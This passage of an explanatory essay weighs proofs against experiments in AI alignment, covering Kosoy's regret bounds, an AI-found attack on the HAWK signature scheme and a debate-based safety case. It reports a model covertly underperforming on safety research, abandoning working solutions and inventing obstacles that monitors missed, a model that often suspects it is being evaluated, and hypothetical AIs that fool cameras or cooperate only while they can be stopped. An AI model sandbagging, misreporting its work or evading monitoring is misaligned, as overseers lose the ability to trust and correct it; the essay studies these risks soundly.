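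| Agreement analysis | Communication needed to agree on objectives | Upper bound with high probability; worst-case lower bound | Agents are rational and honest | Agreement is always possible; its cost grows at least in proportion to the number of unrelated objectives | Dishonest AIs; bounds too large to use; the step from agreement to action |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Effects of a system's actions | Proof, or bound on a probability, for everything the world model allows | The world model and the specification are right | Properties of simple control systems and of some software | Models of people; a specification of harm |
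| Bayesian guard | Chance that a single action causes harm | Upper bound with high probability | The true hypothesis has a prior probability above a known limit | Bounds for independent data and for an agent's own data | Computing the posterior; data about harm; excessive caution |

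## Dividing the work between proof and experiment

Each guarantee in the table above depends on an assumption about people, AIs or the world that can't be proved. Researchers have to test these assumptions by observation and measure any values that the theorems don't specify.

Suppose a theorem shows that a learner's regret after T steps is C√T, where C depends on the environment and nobody can calculate it. A team runs the learner for 10,000 steps and measures a regret of 300, so C is 3. The team can then predict a regret of 3,000 after a million steps. Without the theorem, the team might have assumed that regret grows in proportion to time and predicted 30,000. The measurement alone fits both predictions. Even with the theorem, the prediction fails if C changes, for instance if the learner reaches a part of the environment it never saw in the first 10,000 steps.

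### Security proofs and their critics

Kosoy's usual model for this division of labor is cryptography. Most security proofs are reductions, which describe how to convert any successful attack on a protocol into a solution to a mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. If the problem is hard, the protocol is secure. Users still have to trust that the problem is hard and that their software matches the protocol in the proof.

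Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that such proofs often guarantee less than the name suggests, partly because the conversion can be inefficient. Suppose it turns an attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long, and the best known way to solve the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The theorem then excludes only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps. For a recommended setting of one random-bit generator, Koblitz and Menezes found that the theorem excluded only attacks that take less than one step.

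Proofs can also be wrong. Cryptographers accepted a proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, from 1994 until Victor Shoup found a gap in it in 2001. Even a correct proof covers only the attacks in its definition of security, which may leave out measuring how long a chip takes to decrypt a message. And some proofs assume the difficulty of a new problem that researchers devised for one protocol and few people have tried to solve.

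Kosoy could accept all of this, since it is about what people infer from the theorems. But regret bounds have the same weak points. Many are vacuous at realistic sizes, and their assumptions about advisors and users are newer than most of those in cryptography.

### What HAWK's proof assumed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would become a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. HAWK starts from the simplest lattice, whose points have whole-number coordinates, and publishes a disguised description of it. The private key is the information that undoes the disguise.

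The *HAWK* specification (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can forge the scheme's signatures can also solve the "one more shortest vector problem". In this problem, an attacker sees the disguised lattice and many short vectors in it, and has to find another that doesn't follow trivially from those. The reduction is efficient, losing a factor of only about 1,000 for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions.

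However, the problem is easy at the key sizes the designers chose, because the first vector in the public description is already short enough to count as a solution. Bos and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their reduction "vacuous", though they knew of no way to turn that vector into a forgery. Larger keys would have fixed this, but they wanted small keys. They treated the proof as evidence that the design was sound and used experiments and known attacks to set the key sizes. From these they estimated that recovering a HAWK-512 private key would take about 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations.

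The designers had already revised the assumption once, because other researchers had found a symmetry of the lattice that made the original version of the problem easy to solve. The revised definition excludes that solution.

### The attack

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much faster way to recover HAWK's private keys. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review.

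Earlier work had shown that an attacker who found an unexpected symmetry of HAWK's lattice could recover the key from a lattice of half the size, but nobody knew how to find such a symmetry. Cryptanalysts had used only one symmetry of the underlying number system, complex conjugation. The new attack uses a different symmetry of the number system to compute a second lattice from the public key, whose shortest vectors reveal the unexpected symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, proved that the method works and estimated how much computation it requires.

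| Version | Earlier estimate | Cost by the proven method | Heuristic estimate for the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁴⁷ |

In the heuristic estimates, the exponents fall by 46 and 49 percent, which fits the common description that the attack halved HAWK's key strength. With the proven method, they fall by 28 and 37 percent. For HAWK-512, at a billion billion operations per second and ignoring memory requirements, the proven method's 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years, while the heuristic estimate of 2⁸¹ would take less than a month. Straznickas and Weis also ran a version of the attack on HAWK-256, a weakened scheme that the designers had published as a target, and recovered private keys within a few hours on one server.

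The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29. Their website, *Hawk*, explains that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive.

### What the case shows

The attack doesn't contradict the security proof. An attacker with the private key can forge signatures, and by the theorem a forger can solve the "one more" problem, which was already easy at these key sizes. The designers' extrapolation failed because they estimated only how known attacks would perform on larger keys, and nobody had thought of this one. Nothing suggests that their estimates were wrong for the known attacks.

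Two years without a successful attack was weak evidence that none existed. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack combined well-known tools, and that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain of them. The strength of failed attacks as evidence depends on how much effort went into them, and AI has made it much easier to search for attacks.

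Even standards that have had far more scrutiny are open to this kind of revision. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a new quantum algorithm that in theory weakens the mathematics behind two US encryption standards. The algorithm poses no practical threat, since breaking the encryption in use would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long. But Anthropic is now slightly less confident in both standards over the long run. The US standards agency has already chosen a backup that relies on different mathematics.

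HAWK also had a more ordinary gap between analysis and software. Its designers claimed it had certain protections beyond preventing forgery, but *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that the claim is false for HAWK as specified. In some of the relevant attacks, the attacker chooses a public key, and HAWK's reference software barely checks the keys it receives.

Still, the precise assumptions made the damage easier to assess. Straznickas and Weis could show that the attack doesn't apply to Falcon, a similar-looking scheme, and state which number systems are not vulnerable to it.

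Alignment researchers would find it harder to test their assumptions this way. HAWK's designers could invite anyone to break a weakened version, because a broken practice key harms nobody. Alignment researchers can look for situations in which a human advisor walks into a trap, but only for traps they can stage safely. A capable AI may also put its advisor in situations that no test included, whereas a lattice stays the same however capable its attacker becomes.

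### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one whose central evidence is theory about training. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Developers send the agent a question, and it works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center.

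The developers have trained the agent by prover-estimator debate and continue this training while the agent works. The argument is that training has brought the debaters close to the best play the game allows, and that debaters who play this well give few wrong answers. The argument is also that continued training keeps the error rate below some limit ε, and that the company can tolerate errors at that rate. These claims depend on very different kinds of premises.

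| Premise | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play well | Proof | An error in the proof, or a bound too large for real models |
| Training has settled down | Measurement of how much further training helps | Rewards that keep changing |
| It has settled on the best play | Weak evidence from simpler games | One debater improves greatly when the other's strategy stays fixed |
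| Neither debater avoids a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it | No reliable method yet | A rewarding strategy that the model knows but never tried |
| A debate gives nearly the same answer as checking the whole argument | Proof | An error in the proof, or a false argument that wins because nobody can find its flaw |
| Checking the whole argument would reveal the truth | Theoretical arguments and attempts to break the method | A false claim that passes because a word changes meaning between subclaims |
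| Human judgments, and the model that imitates them, have little systematic error | Trial debates, including some with known answers, and tests of the model for deception | A bias that the judges share |
| Small errors in the judgments don't change the result | None yet | Research questions whose answers depend on every step |
| The error rate stays below ε during use | Continued training on the agent's work | Errors that build up between updates |
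| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Worst-case analysis of the setting | A few bad actions that do great damage together |

Only two of the ten premises would have a proof, and even those proofs could be wrong, since the debate theorem needed a correction in 2026. Guan and Hou's small debaters settled into uninformative strategies, which is evidence against assuming that training finds the best play.

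The last premise is demanding because Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it can. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1 percent of them are wrong, the company has to show that about ten actions chosen by an expert saboteur would be tolerable. The theory behind continued training also requires mistakes to be cheap. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can lose, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss is at most of order

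ρk√T.

If ρ is 0.001, k is 100 and T is a million, the limit is 100, or 0.0001 per decision. If one decision could cause a loss of 1,000, the limit would be 100 million, which offers no useful protection.

Some of the numbers have to come from experiments. One is the chance that a false paper passes several debates, which a finished paper must do before developers use it. If a false paper passes one debate 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, it passes five with a probability of one in 100,000. But if false papers pass because the judges share a blind spot, five debates may be no better than one. The debate theorem takes the human judgments as given, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

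Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch. They suggest combining it with other arguments, such as ones based on behavioral tests, so that the overall case could hold even if one argument were flawed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after building it. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism by including continued training, but it begins with a training method rather than a survey of what could go wrong in the company's research.

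### Kosoy's route to an implementation

Kosoy wants theorems to cover more of the system than the debate theorem does. That theorem describes a game, and experiments have to show whether models learn to play it well through ordinary training. In her plan, the learning algorithm would have a regret bound, and engineers would use experiments to fill in the bound's unknown quantities, check its assumptions and catch mistakes in the analysis.

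She thinks theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful for predicting how a system will behave at a new scale or in a new domain. The theory doesn't have to give every number, just as the theorem about C√T didn't have to give C.

If this plan worked, developers would no longer have to hope that training finds good play, because the bound would apply to the algorithm they run. They would still have to study how people judge and make decisions. The debate sketch has the advantage of starting from the kind of model that companies already train, while nobody has a feasible algorithm with the guarantee Kosoy wants. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would arrive in time.

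Another danger is that developers may rely on experiments even when they could have a proof. HAWK's designers knew how to avoid a vacuous reduction, but the larger keys would have made the scheme less attractive, so they relied on experiments instead. An AI developer with a provably safe but expensive algorithm would be tempted to use a cheaper one supported only by experiments, probably with much more money at stake.

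### What the 2026 evidence shows about extrapolation

Recent findings give some support to Kosoy's doubts about testing. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a model with this habit behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. If its suspicions don't affect its behavior, developers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3 percent of such situations. But if they want to know how it behaves when it suspects nothing, they can rely only on the 40 or so tests in which it suspected nothing, and the upper limit on misbehavior rises to about 7 percent.

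The finding is a reason to prefer guarantees that hold whatever the model believes about its situation, such as a proof that the software around it can't pass on certain commands. It isn't a reason to prefer generalization bounds, which also assume that the tests resemble later use. Nor does it show that the model would behave worse if it didn't suspect it was being tested.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives a clearer example of a result that failed to carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap in performance between coding tasks that OpenAI presented as safety research and matched tasks that it presented as capabilities research. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 percent in the capabilities tasks. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles,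 and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

That fits Kosoy's argument about extrapolation, but a well-designed experiment revealed the gap, which no existing theorem had predicted. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so nobody can say how it will change in the next model. The debate sketch might not easily catch such behavior either, because a half-hearted research paper can be entirely true. Developers would also need reliable debates about how informative the paper is.

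The best recent evidence for experiment is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This shows that trial and error can produce quick progress without a theory of agents when researchers can measure the failure and safely try again. It doesn't show that the methods work on much larger models, or on failures that nobody has learned to measure. Researchers could test whether the methods scale by applying them to a series of larger models, but the results would be harder to interpret if a model recognized the tests.

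AI is speeding up theory too, as the attack on HAWK and GPT-6 Astra's contribution to Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm show. Checking results can then become the slow part. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a weakened key. Claude also found a faster but still impractical attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Anthropic reports that the model took a week to find it and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Computer-checked proofs can shorten this work, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that experts often still have to check whether the theorem is stated correctly. For a regret bound, they would have to check whether its definitions of a trap, an advisor and the user's utility fit the people and machines in the real system.

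## The dispute over worst-case learning theory as the standard of rigor

Researchers who agree that alignment needs a theory still disagree about what the theory should prove. Kosoy wants an agent to have low regret in every environment within some class, while some critics would accept good average performance under a well-chosen prior. Others doubt that regret is the right thing to measure, or that researchers need theorems at all. These disagreements are largely independent. Christiano, for example, has designed for the worst case without requiring a proof.

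### A good prior or a guarantee

In a long discussion under Kosoy's 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argued for relying on a prior. The discussion began with how humanity has avoided traps so far. Kosoy suggested that people live in a fairly forgiving world, where a small group can hardly ruin things for everyone, so each human life is like one episode of trial and error. Taylor answered that people also avoid traps by thinking, and that nobody could safely learn about nuclear war by starting one.

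Kosoy then proposed a more careful assumption, that learners can explore the world in layers. A weak learner such as evolution rarely falls into a trap, and what it learns lets a stronger learner, such as human society, explore further at little risk. Taylor found the idea interesting but wouldn't trust an algorithm that was safe only if the world worked this way, because she didn't expect that it did.

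No agent can do well in both worlds of the two-button example, so Kosoy asked what assumption should exclude one of them. Taylor would keep both worlds and give up asymptotic optimality, the requirement that regret go to zero in every environment. She would build an agent more like AIXI, with a fixed prior. If such an agent thinks button A is 60 percent likely to lead to heaven, it presses A. It can't do better with what it knows, so a standard that counts this as a failure seems too strict.

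Kosoy objects that an agent of this kind does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but has to act in just one of them. In her example, an agent suspects that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, so it never lifts the arm and never learns that the fear is false. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step if it keeps the arm down, while lifting it gives 0.6 per step forever if the fear is false and 0 if the fear is true. If the agent gives the fear a probability of 20 percent, lifting the arm has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 per step, so it keeps the arm down. This policy is optimal under its prior, but because the fear is actually false, the agent gets 0.1 less per step than it could, forever. The negative result in Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) covers every fixed prior, so the problem isn't limited to this one.

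Applying a worst-case standard to these two worlds wouldn't help either. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret lifts the arm with probability one in six, however strong the evidence for the fear. Kosoy avoids this by applying the standard only to classes that an agent can learn, which means leaving out one of the two worlds. Both approaches therefore require knowledge of the actual world that can't be derived from the mathematics. Taylor needs a good estimate of how likely the fear is to be true, and Kosoy needs a good reason to ignore one of the possibilities.

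Kosoy also wanted to explain why intelligence works so well outside the conditions in which it evolved. Taylor's explanation was that evolution tried many simple priors and kept one that worked. But she came to agree that this doesn't explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory can't explain it for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy suggested building some optimism into the prior, so that it favors worlds in which learning tends to succeed. She noted that the first people to experiment with electricity didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. Taylor called this a hack and compared it to assuming that things usually end up lower than one expects, instead of having a theory of gravity.

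By the end, they were discussing which physical facts make the world forgiving, such as the tendency of effects to stay local. Kosoy summarized several of these facts by saying that people can effectively undo their mistakes as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". A powerful AI might break that condition.

Kosoy has the better argument on computation. She suspected in 2018 that agents could approximate the best policy for a prior only in special cases, such as worlds without traps, and in 2023 she noted that the problem is NP-hard in general. A good prior is therefore not enough if no feasible agent can act on it. Some researchers still pursue the fixed-prior approach in theory. *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, for example, is part of a series meant to make AIXI a standard framework for studying agents and their alignment.

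The disagreement may matter less for alignment than for defining intelligence. Kosoy told Taylor that someone who gave up regret bounds as a definition of intelligence could still use them to guarantee that an AI learns what people know and value.

### What no learner could have guessed

Whether the two-button panel contains a trap depends on how one describes it. Kosoy pointed out that if a fair coin inside the panel decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment instead of two. Even the best policy for that environment reaches heaven only half the time, so an agent that presses either button has no regret. Its chance of reaching heaven is the same as for an agent that considers the two original worlds equally likely, and the only difference is that the uncertainty is now in the environment instead of the agent's beliefs.

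Kosoy's password game raises the same issue in a world without traps. One might hope for a bound of the form

regret ≤ C × K^α × D^β × T^γ, with γ below 1,

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the world, D is its diameter, T is the number of steps, and C, α and β are constants. The hope is reasonable because, as Kosoy notes, Russo and Van Roy proved that regret in slot-machine problems grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned.

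The password game rules out such a bound, because each extra bit in the password adds one to K and about two to D but doubles the number of tries needed. Suppose the password has 40 bits, the rules take another 100 bits to describe, and D is 80. With C, α and β equal to 1 and γ equal to one half, the bound after 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, is roughly 12 billion. By then the learner has had time to try only about 2 percent of the passwords, and its expected regret is over a trillion. With larger constants, the bound still fails, but at longer passwords.

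Kosoy's proposed repair is to measure the random part of a description separately from the structured part. The agent at the terminal then has a single hypothesis in which the password is random, instead of a trillion hypotheses, one for each password. The best policy for that hypothesis also has to guess, so a learner that knows the rules and guesses systematically has no regret. It loses utility only while learning the rules, which are short.

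A learner that ignores useful information still has high regret. If the password is on a note in the next room, for example, the best policy is to go and read it rather than keep guessing. The same would apply to an AI that could ask its user about some detail of what they want. But if the AI has no way to find out, its ignorance counts as bad luck under the repaired bound, even if the result is a disaster for the user. Someone also has to decide which details are random, because a string that looks random to one learner may follow a rule that a better learner could discover.

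### What regret compares

Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley professor who studies the foundations of machine learning, reports that whenever he explains regret, someone asks why anyone should care about it. In *Should Have Known Better* (2026), he describes a game in which one player chooses a sequence of reds and blues in advance, and the other guesses each color before seeing it. A benchmark with access to the whole sequence gets every color right, while the guesser can't expect to get much more than half. Regret against that benchmark is therefore large however well the guesser plays.

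The comparison looks better if the benchmark sees the whole sequence in advance but has to name the same color every time. If the sequence has equal numbers of reds and blues, this benchmark gets half of them right, and random guessing does as well on average, so it has no regret. Recht finds this confusing because the benchmark has more information than the player but less freedom to change its guesses. If the colors alternate for 1,000 rounds, random guessing gets about 500 right and has zero regret, although a player who noticed the pattern could get nearly 1,000.

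Recht accepts regret where the benchmark is something people want. If two slot machines have fixed average payouts, no strategy does better on average than always playing the better machine, so it makes sense to measure how far a learner falls short of that. The same is true of a medical experiment that has to find the better of two treatments while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

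In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), Recht adds that a regret bound can be useful even if nobody cares about its benchmark, because it can imply other results. Suppose a learner revises its prediction rule after each of 10,000 examples, and makes at most 100 more mistakes than the best single rule in hindsight. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, each rule is tested on an example that wasn't used to choose it. The regret bound then implies a generalization bound, because the learner's rules must have, on average, an expected error rate on new examples at most 1 percentage point above the best rule's.

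If both players in a repeated zero-sum game have low regret, their strategies approach an equilibrium. Modern poker programs rely on this principle. It could also matter for debate, because the theorems about debate describe equilibria, but no such convergence theorem covers the way companies train neural networks.

Control engineers also use regret. They have traditionally planned for either typical disturbances or the worst ones. *Introduction to Online Nonstochastic Control* (2026), a talk on a newer approach, describes controllers that have low regret compared with the best controller in a chosen class. An autopilot of this kind has to do nearly as well as the best controller in the class for the weather it meets, whether calm or stormy. Its designers don't have to decide in advance which to expect, but they still have to choose a class that contains good controllers for both.

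Recht's objection applies only partly to Kosoy's work. Her usual benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, which doesn't have to repeat one action. If anything, that policy relies on too much information, including the password and which button to press. But the objection does apply to her bounds for incomplete hypotheses, where the benchmark is only what a hypothesis guarantees. The robust agent that earned 5,000 when 9,000 was available had no regret by that standard. The meaning of any regret bound therefore depends on what information the benchmark uses and which actions it allows.

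Other measures have different weaknesses. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one participant suggests aiming for a bound under which, by time T, an agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ depends on ε and T. Learning theorists call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. It is stronger than a guarantee about the infinite future because it applies by a specific time. But it doesn't limit the agent's losses before T, when the agent may cause damage as it learns. Regret over the agent's whole lifetime includes those losses, which is a good reason to keep using it in safety work.

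### Failure stories instead of theorems

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a less formal method. Christiano has a doctorate in learning theory (Filan, 2021), but his method doesn't require theorems. A researcher proposes a training algorithm and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If the researcher finds one, they change the algorithm, even if that story isn't the most likely outcome. The goal is an algorithm for which nobody can find such a story.

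For example, suppose a company trains an AI to guard a vault and rewards it when the contents look safe to people watching a camera feed. In one story, the AI learns to put a photograph in front of the camera. The researcher might add a second camera, but the AI could learn to fool both. After a few rounds of this, the researcher may decide that the reward has to depend on what the AI knows about the vault, not on what the cameras show. The researcher would then look for stories in which that fails.

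Kosoy is reluctant to rely on luck, and this method avoids it too, since the algorithm has to work however neural networks generalize. Researchers can start before anyone has defined deception precisely, and a single counterexample can save them years of work on a bad idea. The method also avoids the risk of proving a theorem about the wrong definition.

It is hard to know when to stop searching for stories, because the search covers only the ones people imagine. The attack on HAWK shows how much experts can miss. The Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments are meant to be more systematic than stories but less demanding than proofs.

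### Whether the theory can arrive in time

In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023), Kosoy described the plan she prefers for the field, which she calls conservative. Society stops as much other work on AI capabilities as it can. Researchers develop the theory of agents until they can propose, with high confidence, a way to align AI. They then test the theory in experiments that would do little harm if it were wrong, return to the theory if the tests reveal problems, and otherwise try more ambitious tests. Finally, they deploy an AI that can protect the world from unaligned AI.

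She contrasts this with the incrementalist plan, which she attributes to the more safety-conscious AI companies. Under that plan, developers advance capabilities by any means, work out how to align the new system, check the result with experiments and interpretability tools, and repeat.

Kosoy sees three main problems with that plan. An advance in capabilities may leak to less careful developers before anyone has aligned the resulting AI. Developers also can't tell whether they have succeeded, because an AI might cooperate only while it knows that people could stop it. And a sudden advance could make existing alignment methods useless, leaving the most capable AI well ahead of the most capable aligned AI. She adds that companies don't really follow the plan, since they kept advancing capabilities while known failures such as jailbreaks had no general solution. The second problem is more pressing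 now that a model like Claude Mythos 5.2 so often suspects it is being tested.

She acknowledges that the main weakness of her own plan is that someone else could build transformative AI before the theory is ready. In 2023, the theory still had "a long way to go". In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long worked on the mathematics of alignment, shifted its priorities toward policy and outreach. One reader who welcomed the change wrote that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time and concluded that work on capabilities had to slow down.

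Kosoy argues that a competent civilization would choose the conservative plan, but she grants that this doesn't prove it is best for ours. Suppose a finished theory would make AI safe with 90 percent probability, while the incrementalist plan would always be ready in time but would work only 30 percent of the time. If the field could pursue just one, the theory would be the better choice only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being finished in time. In practice the field can pursue both, and even an unfinished theory may improve the incrementalists' tests.

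Theory could also bring dangerous AI closer. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI also helps them make it more capable, and that a science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Kosoy replies that theoretical results only sometimes help capabilities, and usually need further work before anyone can use them. She also expects the risks of AI built on a solid theory to be easier to foresee. To limit the danger, she wants researchers to order their work so that results with direct uses for capabilities come as late as possible.

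Her advice to study what agents can learn before asking whether they can compute it fits that order, but it leaves the most dangerous result for last. A feasible algorithm with low regret over a rich class of worlds would be a very capable agent by definition. If the algorithm could accept different utility functions, someone who stole it could give it their own, and the theorem would still guarantee low regret for the thief's goals.

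### What AI provers change

AI can now do much of the proving. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

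The proof is enormous, but the statement is only that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement since 1859, so they only had to check that the proof established it. Nobody has an equally settled statement of what it means for an AI to be safe, so a computer could certify a correct proof that uses the wrong definition of safety.

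Kosoy and Pathak had already set up the problem when GPT-6 Astra contributed to their algorithm by improving the regret bound. This shows how researchers and AI models might divide the work.

How much faster proving would speed up the field depends on how much of the work is proving. If proofs take 60 percent of the time and definitions and assumptions take the rest, making proofs instant would make the work two and a half times as fast, and if proofs take 90 percent, ten times as fast. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that her agenda had many problems that researchers could work on in parallel without much further preparation, so faster proving should help it more than it would help a program still looking for its first definitions.

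An AI prover could also help with definitions, by showing that two of them are equivalent or that an assumption makes a theorem vacuous. Kosoy's first conjecture about inferring a person's utility function was false, as a reader pointed out after she published it. A prover might have found the counterexample before publication. But a prover couldn't settle whether a formula captures what people mean by harm, or whether real advisors avoid traps, because those aren't mathematical questions.

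Making proofs easier to produce may even make bad definitions more common. If researchers ask an AI to find assumptions under which some bound holds, it can always succeed by assuming that the advisor never makes a mistake. Real cases would be harder to spot, because the convenient assumption could be one of fifty plausible ones. The AI may also be biased. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Lean would reject a false proof from such a model, but it would not detect a definition that is slightly too weak.

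Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists raised a related concern in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but warned that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Alignment differs from pure mathematics here, because a guarantee can protect people even if nobody understands its proof, provided the definitions are right and the assumptions hold.

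But people need some understanding of a proof to judge those conditions. In a proof of 17 million lines, it's hard to tell which assumption the result depends on most, or how badly the guarantee fails if that assumption is slightly false. Because HAWK's designers understood the reduction, they knew that their security proof was vacuous at the key sizes they had chosen. Kosoy also argued for theory partly because it would help people think clearly about AI, and a proof that nobody has understood can't do that.

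Kosoy wouldn't rely on proofs alone either. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, she says that to know an AI is aligned, she would also want experiments and other sciences to validate the theory's assumptions. That requires studying people and physical systems, which can take months or years even if the theorems are proved quickly.

AI provers also make her conservative plan harder to carry out. The plan depends on delaying results that help capabilities, but anyone with access to the same models can use them to look for a better learning algorithm. The provers also came from the kind of capabilities research that the plan would have stopped.
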